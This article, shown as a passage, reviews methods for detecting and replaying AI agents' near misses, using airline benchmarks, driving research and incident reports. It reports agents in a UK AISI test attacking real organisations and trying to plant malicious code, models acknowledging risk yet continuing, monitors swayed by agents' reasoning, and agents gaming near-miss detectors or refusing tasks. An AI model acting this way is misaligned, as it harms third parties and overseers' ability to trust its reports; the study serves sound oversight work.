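| Direct search by GPT-5.1-Codex | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 1.00 |
| Direct search by Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 1.00 |

The perfect scores in the first row come from about 28 near misses. A method that catches 90% of near misses on average would still catch all 28 about 5% of the time. The researchers also picked this method because it did best of the four on these runs, so it will probably do a little worse on new ones. The second row shows how much the results depend on the generated code, since more than half of that program's alarms were false.

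### What the airline tasks showed

Rabinovich and colleagues then ran six models on the 50 airline tasks of τ2-verified, a corrected version of a common benchmark for service agents. Each model did every task four times, for a total of 200 runs per model, with another language model playing the customer. The near-miss counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Runs that changed data | Near misses | Share of those runs |
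|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17 | 17% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 12 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 14 | 12% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 12 | 8% |

These counts are too small to rank the models reliably. Even the gap between 17 and 8 near misses could be mostly chance, especially since four attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes.

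The paper's introduction is wrong to describe the range of 8% to 17% as a share of successfully completed runs. Qwen2.5-72b changed data in 144 of its 200 runs but reached the correct final state in only about 78, so the 144 must include failures. Of the runs in which it changed data and succeeded, at least 15% were near misses.

The check that agents skipped most often was whether a new flight was available before they moved a customer onto it. The researchers had added two tools to the benchmark, including one for looking up a flight's status, so that every required check would be possible. Agents also relied on the payment method stored with the original booking without checking that it was still in the customer's account. Models that openly broke more rules did not have more near misses, so counting violations cannot replace looking for skipped checks.

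### If the customer's claim were false

The detector shows that the agent acted without a fact it should have had. It doesn't determine what would have happened if that fact had been different, so it can't distinguish a skipped check that risked a small refund from one that risked a patient's life.

These agents resemble the driver who read a message on an empty road. The action was already careless, and the luck lay in the customer's honesty. To turn the alarm into a counterfactual, a reviewer would keep the agent's action and change the circumstances:

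1. Copy the database as it was at the start of the run.
2. Move the booking date back three days and leave the customer's message as it was.
3. Carry out the recorded cancellation on the copy, and let the agent continue from there.
4. Check whether the final state breaks a rule, and how much it cost.

The skipped lookup makes the second and third steps unusually reliable. If the agent never read the booking date, directly or through another tool, changing the date doesn't affect anything the agent saw before the cancellation, so it would have made the same call. The reviewer doesn't need a model of the agent to know that. After the call, the reviewer has to run the agent live, because the tool's reply might reveal the real date and prompt a correction.

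Some alarms would disappear at this point. If the airline's software refuses late refunds, the false claim leads to an error message and no loss. If the refund goes through, the reviewer can estimate the loss. For a $400 ticket, if 2% of customers misremember when they booked, skipping the check costs an average of $8 per run. That estimate holds only while customers are honest. Rabinovich and colleagues mention a clinic's booking assistant dealing with a customer who claims to be a Gold member, which earns a discount. Virtually every agent accepted the claim without checking it. Once people learn that such claims work, a larger share of them will be false.

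The detector also passes any agent that made the right lookup, even if it ignored the result. A reviewer can test whether the agent used the result by changing it and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) provides a program for this kind of test. It records a run and every tool response, then runs the agent again with one response altered. The agent gets the recorded responses as long as it makes the same calls as before. Once its calls differ, they go to the real tools. If the altered response gives a booking date three days ago and the agent still cancels, the original lookup was not a safeguard against a wrong cancellation.

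Mazumder and Lia ran five agent configurations on ten scenarios with out-of-date data, and on average an agent handled only five correctly. In one scenario, three of the five gave India's population from the 2011 census as the current figure, although the data they received included the year. The researchers wrote these scenarios themselves, so the rates don't show how often agents make this mistake in normal use. But Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the agents' record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

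### How much one wrong step matters

A long run contains many steps, and a detector can't test alternatives at all of them. Cuadron and colleagues looked for the steps that matter most, using τ-Bench, the family of benchmarks from which the airline tasks come. They divided tool calls into those that change data and those that only read it. For each run, they counted how far the number of calls of each type differed from the number in a successful reference run, and fitted

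log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · d_change + β₂ · d_read,

where p is the chance of success, d_change is the difference in the number of calls that change data, and d_read is the difference in calls that only read.

For GPT-5, Qwen3-Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4, each extra unit of d_change cut the odds of success by 87% to 96% on the airline tasks and by 55% to 92% on the retail tasks. Each extra unit of d_read cut the odds by 1% to 19%. The d_change ranges come from the table of results; the abstract swaps the airline and retail figures.

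Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so an agent that succeeds 60% of the time has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Cutting those odds by 87% would leave 0.195, which is a 16% chance of success. A 55% cut would leave a 40% chance, and a 19% cut would leave a 55% chance.

Part of this result follows from how the benchmark scores runs. A run succeeds only if the final database matches the expected one, which an extra call that changes data will usually prevent and an extra lookup can't. The count also misses an important type of error, because cancelling the wrong booking in place of the right one leaves d_change at zero. The comparison is also between different runs, so a confusing task could cause both the extra calls and the failure. To separate these, an experiment could insert one wrong call into a successful run and let the agent continue.

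Only 14% to 18% of steps changed data, so a detector can still narrow its search to about a sixth of the steps by considering alternatives only at those.

A reviewer who relied on the regression alone, though, would ignore the near misses that Rabinovich and colleagues found. Each is a missing lookup, which hardly affects success because most customers tell the truth. A statistic based on outcomes gives little weight to a check that is needed only once in fifty runs, however bad that one run would be.

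Cuadron and colleagues also tested a safeguard that asks the user to confirm each step that changes data, reminds the agent of the rules beforehand, and keeps the stored conversation short. With Qwen3-Thinking, it raised success on the airline tasks by 28% relative to the model without it. The confirmation step would not stop a customer who wants an undeserved refund, because that customer would confirm the cancellation.

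### Replaying a run

When the alternative is an action by the agent itself, the reviewer needs to run the agent again. The simplest way is to save the state just before a step, restore it and let the model continue. The saved state has to include the agent's conversation and everything else the agent can affect. If the reviewer restores the conversation but not the database, the agent may find the flight already cancelled. If the tools are connected to real services, the agent may pay a bill twice. Wang and colleagues note this problem in current systems for restoring agents.

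A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, at random according to probabilities it calculates. Repeated runs from one saved state therefore differ, and the share that end in harm estimates how likely the agent was to cause harm from that point. This can take many runs. If an agent has a 3% chance of deleting the live backup, a reviewer needs 99 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. Where the model's probabilities are available, the reviewer can calculate the chance of a particular command by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

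Repeated sampling forecasts what the agent might do. To find out what it would have done in this run if the customer had written something else, the reviewer has to reuse the run's random draws. In 2024, Chatzi and colleagues proposed doing this for text with the Gumbel-max model, which gives each possible token at each position its own random Gumbel value. The reviewer changes the earlier text, keeps these values and generates the rest again.

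Suppose an agent that reads "I booked this morning" cancels at once with probability 0.7 and looks up the booking with probability 0.3. In the recorded run it cancelled. Had the customer written "yesterday, I think", the probability of cancelling at once would have been 0.4. Treating the two actions as single tokens, the two methods give different answers:

- With new draws, the agent cancels in 40% of replays.
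- With the draws kept, every draw that leads to cancelling after the second message also leads to it after the first. The run is one of the 70% that cancelled after the first message, so the chance that it would still have cancelled is 0.4/0.7, or 57%.

Nobody can check whether the Gumbel-max assumption holds for patients or weather, but a language model's random choices come from code. A developer who has logged the random numbers can rerun that code to learn what it would have produced, without inferring anything. If the code turns random numbers into tokens in some other way, the answer can differ from the Gumbel-max answer when there are more than two candidate tokens. People who use a model through a company's interface may have neither the probabilities nor the random numbers, in which case they can only sample repeatedly.

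Keeping the draws also becomes less meaningful as the new text diverges from the old. If the new version has one extra word near the start, the Gumbel values for position 40 apply to a different part of the sentence. The words then change for reasons unrelated to the customer's message, as happens when a simulator draws an extra random number.

| Method | Stays as recorded | Changes | Question it answers |
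|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling from a saved state | everything up to that step | the model's random draws | How often would the agent do this from here? |
| Replay with one tool response altered | the other responses, until the agent makes different calls | one fact the agent reads, and usually the model's draws | Does the agent act on this fact? |
| Replay with the random draws kept | the draws behind each token | the earlier text or an action | What would the agent have done in this run? |

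All three require deciding where to start. Wang and colleagues found that in the median run, the error entered 18% of the way through, long before anything visibly failed. In 37 of 88 runs, it entered before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or rule that the restored agent would have followed again. One copy of a language model made these annotations for each run, so the exact shares are uncertain. They still suggest that a reviewer who replays only the last step before a cancellation will often replay a mistake the agent had already made.

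In the airline tasks, a language model plays the customer, so a reviewer can change the agent and rerun the conversation as often as they like. A conversation with a real person happens only once, so any replay that continues past that person's next message depends on a model of them.

### The UK institute's runs in July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a simulated computer network to break into, according to its *Incident Report*. The models had access to the open internet, and some of the developers' safety filters were switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's actions occurred in one run, so the other nine runs with such actions were among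 Mythos 5's 43.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, but the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm. It warns against drawing strong conclusions from the numbers, because the conditions differed from those of public use and some task descriptions misled the agent into believing the task had no permitted solution. However, agents behaved this way in some runs even when they had the instructions they needed.

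The agent had already acted badly, so the counterfactual to consider is a different response from someone else. AISI writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because safety depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

Nobody has quantified that margin. The nuclear regulators' failure memory approach would need the probability that a maintainer accepts such code, and no estimate of it has been published. The harm would also have depended on how many people installed the code before anyone noticed. The activity began on 25 July and AISI discovered it on 28 July, so code accepted early on could have been public for days.

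Replays have provided one part of the calculation. In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up on why the model behaved as it did, and Anthropic published a separate analysis. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the run many times from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

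The 83% rate shows that the attempt was likely once the run had reached that point. It doesn't measure how often runs reach that point, and the overall count of 10 in 122 suggests that most never do. It also doesn't measure how often maintainers would accept the code. If they accepted it 2% of the time, the chance of both an attempt and acceptance from that point would be 0.83 × 0.02, or 1.7%. If they accepted it half the time, the chance would be 42%. The figures for the other models also need careful interpretation, because those models continued from reasoning that Mythos 5 had written and that they might never have produced themselves.

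Replays of this kind require access to the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, wants outside researchers to have that access after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to ask whether the agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. Answering this near-miss question requires replaying the incident with the circumstances changed.

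### Agents as judges of their own near misses

An agent could review its own runs, which would be cheaper than having people read them. To do this well, it would have to know which actions are dangerous, recognise one in a long record, and work out what would have happened if chance events had gone differently.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured the first two of these abilities in language models from 2023 to early 2025. They collected 328 runs in which agents had done something risky with simulated tools, and built three tests from them. In the knowledge test, the model read a short abstract description, such as an agent deleting files without checking whether they were important, and judged whether this was risky. In the identification test, it judged the actual run. In the execution test, it continued the run from just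 before the risky action.

| Test | Share passed |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | over 98% |
| Identification | 60% to 88%, average 78% |
| Execution | 5% to 26%, average 13% |

A model that can identify an action as dangerous in general terms therefore still misses the danger in about one example in five when given the details. The second row matters most for near-miss detection, and it probably overstates how well the models would do. Every run in the test was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100%. The test doesn't measure false alarms, which a detector would mostly produce on the many harmless runs. The runs also came from a mix of agents, so the test doesn't show whether a model judges its own runs less strictly.

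The last row looks worse than it should because the researchers chose situations in which agents had already acted dangerously, and a model passed only with the highest safety score. More capable models did not have a clearly smaller gap between identification and execution, but none of the models tested is recent. The UK case offers newer evidence of the same gap. Kumari reports that when AISI asked Mythos 5 whether continuing would cause harm, the model often acknowledged the risk and continued anyway.

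This gap is useful because a model can criticise an action that it would have taken. Tang and colleagues added a step that rewrote the run as an abstract description, then had a second copy of the same model check each proposed action. With both steps, the average pass rate on the execution test rose from 14% to 69%. A reviewer of near misses could use the same rewriting, and could judge whether the action was risky before seeing how the run ended, so that the good outcome can't influence the answer. The reviewer then needs to see the ending to work out the counterfactual, because the ending may contain evidence about the chance factors, as when the first car's safe stop showed that the road was dry.

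Working out what would have happened otherwise is the least tested of the three abilities. In *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) survey the research and find that advanced models score very well on counterfactual questions. Most of that evidence comes from a benchmark in which each question gives one premise and asks what would have happened without it. A near miss in an agent's log may involve thousands of lines, several events that affect each other, and an unrecorded chance factor. Zhao, Yan and Hu conclude that high scores on the simple questions don't show whether models can handle such cases. No study cited here has tested current models on their own runs that ended well.

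The survey also reports that, in tests of whether one event in a text caused another, GPT models tended to infer causes where there were none, which would produce false alarms in a near-miss detector. Qwen models often inferred no cause even when the text contained enough evidence for one, which would lead a detector to overlook near misses. Two reviewers built on different models could therefore disagree about the same log for reasons unrelated to the agent.

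The record also contains the agent's own explanations, which can mislead a reviewer. METR used AI models to help it investigate an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist Hjalmar Wijk says that the agents' reasoning often swayed the models' analysis, which he calls "very credulous". The models were similar to those under investigation, so an agent reviewing its own actions could go wrong in the same way. Kumari reports that Mythos 5's reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated, and a reviewer that accepted this premise would rate the possible harm as zero.

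The Eurasia Review opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that near-miss records should be based on tool logs, network records and the accounts of the people affected, because an agent's fluent explanation can't replace them. It adds that a second model can help with monitoring only if the monitored agent can't rewrite the evidence. The IBM detector already works roughly this way, since it accepts only what a tool returned, not what the customer said.

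The same division of work would suit the counterfactual step. A language model can read a log and propose what might have been different, such as a false claim, an older booking date or a less careful maintainer. A program can then make that change in a copy of the system and run it, so the verdict on the database doesn't depend on the model's prediction of what would have happened. The maintainer's decision can't be rerun this way, so the reviewer has to estimate from other cases how often people in that position say yes.

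## Testing a detector when the alternative never happened

If a reviewer estimates that the maintainer would have accepted the malicious code 2% of the time, nobody can check the estimate against that day's events, because the maintainer rejected the code. Every verdict on a real episode has this problem. The IBM detector's perfect scores don't solve it, since the labels recorded only whether the agent had skipped a check, which anyone can see in the log. Human labels for the counterfactual would be guesses, and a good outcome tends to make people's guesses too lenient. Designers can still test a detector indirectly with a simulator or accident records, or by changing the model's assumptions.

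### A simulator that keeps its random seeds

A simulator can compute both outcomes. The tester would proceed as follows:

1. Run an episode and store its random seed.
2. Give the detector the log but not the seed, and get its probability that some alternative would have caused serious harm.
3. Run the alternative with the stored seed.
4. Repeat this for many episodes and compare.

If the detector assigns a 30% probability of harm to each of a thousand episodes, about 300 of them should end in harm in step 3. This comparison exposes mistakes in abduction, the search for alternatives and the code. For example, a detector that skipped abduction would still give the first car a 10% chance of crashing after a delay of 0.9 s, but none of the car's safe drives would end in a crash when replayed with the stored seed.

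The result holds only for that simulator. A detector built on the Gumbel-max model would score perfectly in a simulated warehouse with an oil leak but detect none of the near misses in a simulated warehouse with the trolley, although the crash rates are identical. Testers can make the check harder by using simulators that work differently from the detector's own model, but they still can't learn from the check whether the real robot's warehouse is like the one with the oil leak or the one with the trolley.

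A simulator can also reproduce ordinary traffic well and still be wrong about crashes. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) reports simulations of five junctions in Leeds, for five hours each, using a driver model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. The simulated speeds and times to collision (TTC) resembled field data. At one junction, however, the simulated crash rate was 47,304 a year, compared with 2.67 police-reported crashes a year at the real junction. Three other junctions had no simulated crashes, but this is little evidence of accuracy, because a junction with one crash a year would almost never have one in a given five hours. A rule-based simulator produced no crashes anywhere because its drivers always keep a safe distance. Neither simulator would be a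 good source of true answers about real collisions.

### Do near misses predict accidents?

Accident records can't show whether a single episode was a near miss. But if near misses indicate real danger, drivers and places with more near misses should also have more accidents.

Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, examined this with data from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded everyday driving with video and motion sensors. They defined a near-crash as a situation in which somebody had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash. The data contained 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes, or about 11 to 1. Each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with 1.23 times as many crashes. Their fitted formula, exp(−2.31 + 0.21n), where n is the driver's number of near-crashes,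 gives 0.10 crashes for a driver with no near-crashes and 0.81 for a driver with ten.

Both counts cover the same period, so they don't show that near-crashes predict later crashes. Distance driven may also explain part of the link, because people who drive more have more opportunities for both.

The ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with traffic density, road alignment and surface condition, so pooling the two can distort estimates of risk. Suppose a habit triples crashes but only doubles near-crashes. For every crash and 11 near-crashes without the habit, there are 3 crashes and 22 near-crashes with it. The pooled count rises from 12 to 25, so the habit appears to only roughly double the risk. In the 100-Car data, pooled estimates were more precise than estimates from crashes alone but always lower, so Guo and colleagues treat them as a lower bound on the risk.

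The link between near-crashes and crashes is weakest for drivers who don't react. When the danger came from the vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. This is partly because a near-crash, by definition, requires someone to make an evasive manoeuvre. Recorded near-crashes therefore mostly involve people who were alert enough to escape, and they leave out a driver who reads a message on an empty road. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* found a "severe discrepancy" involving rear-striking near-crashes in the same data.

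*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) used manual severity ratings of 2,000 near-crashes from a later US study. It supports using near-crashes to study events of moderate and high severity, but leaves better evidence on extreme crashes to future research.

The largest comparison for places uses hard braking. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) matched braking data from Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. In both states, segments with more hard braking per mile had more crashes per mile, after adjustment for road type, ramps and lanes. The link was much stronger in Virginia. If their model uses the natural logarithm, doubling the braking rate goes with 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. At one California freeway merge,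 cars braked hard more than 70 times as often as on the state's average freeway. By the California coefficient, a 70-fold difference would go with only 9% more crashes.

The braking data came from September 2025 and the crashes from earlier years, so the study links braking to lasting features of a road, such as a badly placed ramp. It does not show that braking data successfully forecast crashes.

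### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

A count of near misses doesn't give the probability of a crash, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, offers a way to estimate it. The analyst takes the smallest TTC in each conflict, where zero means a crash, and fits a curve to the values below a threshold u. Extending the curve to zero gives

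R = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ),

the chance that a conflict below the threshold becomes a crash. Here σ is the scale of the curve and ξ its shape. When ξ is negative, R is zero if the bracket is zero or less.

Liu and colleagues did this with the conflicts in their simulations. With the learned driver model, their estimates fell within the 95% interval for the real crash rate at all five junctions. The rule-based model gave a zero or invalid estimate at every junction. The learned model's result is weaker than it looks, because the five junctions had only 17 reported crashes in total over three years, so the intervals are wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals.

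The estimates also depended on how the researchers combined the simulated hours. They got five hits when they fitted each hour separately and averaged the results, but three when they pooled the hours first. At one junction the estimate fell from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. In the formula, a small change in the shape can cause a drop this large. With u = 1.4 s and σ = 0.4, a shape of −0.25 gives a crash probability of about 1 in 4,100, a shape of −0.28 gives 1 in 1.2 million, and a shape of −0.29 makes a crash impossible.

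Researchers without crash records can test the curve on near misses left out of the fit. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) did so with sensor data from Waymo's vehicles. The model predicted too many near misses at the severe thresholds and too few at the milder ones. As Laughter notes, the method also starts from conflicts that occurred, so it misses risky states that never became conflicts.

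### Changing the assumptions

A reviewer can also test whether a verdict holds under reasonable changes to the model. The claim that the first car would have crashed after another 0.2 s of delay assumes that it braked at 7 m/s². Above 7.5 m/s², the car would have stopped in time despite the extra delay. Below 6.25 m/s², it would have crashed even without the delay, which contradicts the record. If the car might have braked at 8 m/s², the verdict is therefore uncertain. The second car would have avoided a crash with the same extra delay at any deceleration above 2.5 m/s², which was possible even on the wet road, so the opposite verdict on that drive is robust.

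Reviewers should also check whether a verdict depends on the model of human behavior. In the 38 near-crashes that Olleja replayed, the two regulatory driver models reacted 1.2 s apart on average, and the slower one crashed three times. If swapping one model for the other changes a verdict, that verdict depends on an assumption about reaction time, and the reviewer should report it.

The bounds for Markov decision processes are a more systematic version of this test, since they cover every causal model that fits the transition probabilities. But agreement between models is reassuring only if they don't share a mistake. If every model leaves out the car behind, they can all wrongly predict that braking earlier would have been safe.

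### Near misses per what?

If a detector finds 20 near misses one month and 40 the next, the agent may be getting worse, but it may also have done twice as much work, or the developers may have improved the detector. Santoro (2026) makes this argument about incident reports in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. We can't turn a count into a rate without knowing the number of opportunities for harm. For driving, we can use miles driven, but most uses of AI have no agreed unit.

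In hospitals, for example, the denominator could be every output of an AI system, every clinical decision that used one, or every patient encounter in which one was active. Each choice gives a different rate for the same harms. In the airline tasks, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen2.5-72b each had 12 near misses in 200 runs, or 6%. Among only the runs in which they changed data, the rate was 14% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8% for Qwen2.5-72b. The second denominator is better for measuring how carefully an agent acts, because an agent that changes nothing has no opportunity to skip these checks. An airline estimating its total losses would still need the rate over all runs.

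### False alarms when near misses are rare

Suppose a detector catches 90% of near misses. Its usefulness also depends on how often it flags runs that weren't near misses and on how common near misses are. This table assumes 10,000 runs.

| True near misses | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 50 | 1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
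| 50 | 0.1% | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| 700 | 5% | 630 | 465 | 58% |

The first and last rows describe the same detector. Its precision is 58% on tasks where 7% of runs are near misses, as in the labelled airline runs, but 8% on tasks where only 0.5% are. A developer therefore can't expect the precision measured on a benchmark to hold in ordinary use.

The alarm rate in the first row, 5.4%, also overstates the true near-miss rate of 0.5% about tenfold. An analyst who knows the false-alarm rate f and recall s can correct the alarm rate a with (a − f)/(s − f), but a small error in f can greatly change the result. If f is 5% and the analyst uses 4.5%, the formula gives 1.1%, more than twice the true near-miss rate.

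Finding the missed cases is harder still. In the first row, 5 near misses are among about 9,450 runs without an alarm, so a reviewer who reads 200 of those runs will very probably find none. The simulator test helps because the tester can create as many near misses as needed.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

Researchers often measure a failure predictor by its AUROC, the chance that a random failed run gets a higher risk score than a random successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A predictor can get a high AUROC by recognising difficult tasks. Suppose an agent fails an easy task in 10 of 100 runs and a hard one in 90 of 100. A predictor that gives every run of the hard task the same high score, and every run of the easy task the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 200 runs but only 0.5 within either task.

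A near-miss detector could pass a test by flagging every drive at night, without picking out the one that almost ended in a crash. To check for this kind of shortcut, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how much of a monitor's performance remains when the comparison is limited to runs of the same model on the same task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends reporting this comparison and counting an alarm as useful only if the action it triggers, such as a retry, fixes the failure.

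### Acting on an alarm

Interrupting an agent can lower its success rate even when the failure predictor is accurate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict during a run whether an agent would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. On questions that require several facts, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38% and left another's at about 70%.

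Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention. Let r be the share of those failures that the intervention repairs, and d the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate changes by

p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, an agent failed 89% of the time, with r about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.

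Better prediction would have helped little on the question-answering tasks. Even if the system had known exactly which runs would fail, undoing actions would have added only 4 to 8 points, and choosing the better of two finished runs would have added 7 to 11. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer.

Vasudev and colleagues studied ordinary task failure and gave a spoiled success the same weight as a failure. If an agent causes serious harm in 1% of runs and an intervention prevents half of it, the intervention raises the success rate only if it spoils fewer than about 0.5% of the good runs. But if one serious harm is as bad as 100 spoiled tasks, the intervention is worthwhile until it spoils about half of the good runs. Developers need to decide how many spoiled tasks are as bad as one serious harm before they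 choose a threshold for the alarm.

### Tested alternatives as memory

Reviewing a run after it ends can't disrupt it, and the result can still improve later decisions. In *XMind*, Guo, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for GPT-6 Astra, a language model that drives a simulated car. At each step the model can change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on.

XMind saves the state of the simulation before each decision. After a crash, it goes back to the last saved moment at which some action could still have prevented it. After a harmless drive, it goes back to the moment of highest risk, if that risk was high enough. It then tries every available action from that moment under four traffic conditions, one unchanged and three in which the surrounding vehicles move differently. After the action, each of two simple driving policies takes over until 4 s have passed.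 An action is "recoverable" if at least one policy avoids a collision in every condition, "dangerous" if both policies crash in at least half of the conditions, and "uncertain" otherwise. XMind stores the moment only if it has both recoverable and dangerous actions.

For harmless drives, this comes close to detecting near misses, but the four conditions mix what would have happened on that drive with what might happen on others. An action that causes a crash only in the actual traffic counts as uncertain. If it causes a crash in two of the altered conditions, it counts as dangerous, even if it would have been safe in the actual traffic.

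During a later drive, the model first chooses an action without using the memory. If the risk is high and the most similar stored moment favours a different action, the model receives the stored results and chooses again. XMind completed 83% to 93% of drives without a collision in three motorway settings, with 90 drives in each. That was six more drives per setting than the best earlier method. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the tested alternatives with the language model's reflections on what had happened. Successful drives fell from 75 to 71 out of 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

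On recorded real traffic, the model's calculated risk was slightly lower with the memory than without it in two datasets, and slightly higher in a third, which was made up of extreme events. The researchers calculated this risk with the same kind of replay that had produced the memory, so the comparison can't reveal errors in the replay.

XMind also drove more slowly than two of the three earlier methods, averaging 10.7 to 11.7 m/s compared with their 13.0 to 15.8 m/s. A drive counted as successful if it lasted 30 steps without a collision, which favours slow driving. The results for the tests without memory don't include speeds, so it isn't clear whether the memory made the car more cautious.

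### Training an agent on the score

XMind leaves the language model unchanged. A developer could instead train an agent by penalising it for near misses. None of the studies above does this, but the way the scores work suggests what could go wrong.

An agent trained to avoid near misses may become too cautious. At 15 m/s, the first driver had a near-miss probability of about 10%. At 14 m/s, with the same reactions and a dry road, it would have been about 0.03%, so a penalty on that probability gives the driver little reason to slow down further. But a reward for a larger margin keeps rising as speed falls, because the margin is 0.13 s at 15 m/s, 1.49 s at 10 m/s and 4.84 s at 5 m/s. An agent trained on that reward would learn to drive very slowly unless the reward also counted progress or stopped growing beyond a sufficient margin. A software agent could similarly lower its near-miss score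 by refusing tasks or asking for confirmation at every step.

The agent could also learn to satisfy the detector without becoming safer. For example, training on the IBM detector's alarms would reward an agent that looked up the booking date and then ignored it. A penalty for hard braking would be worse because hard braking, though a sign of dangerous roads, also prevents crashes. A driver trained to avoid it might brake too gently in an emergency.

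An agent can also get a good score because of errors in the causal model. If the simulated drivers always yield, an agent can learn to cut in front of them at no apparent risk. Even random errors can make a risky action look safe when the agent has many options. Suppose each of 100 actions has a true 10% chance of causing harm, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest estimate will be about 2.5% on average, so the action that looks safest will appear to have only a quarter of its true risk.

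Developers can watch for this by keeping a second detector, built on a different model, out of training. They should also track completed tasks and real accidents. If the training score improves but the second detector finds as many near misses as before, the agent has probably learned to exploit the first detector's errors.
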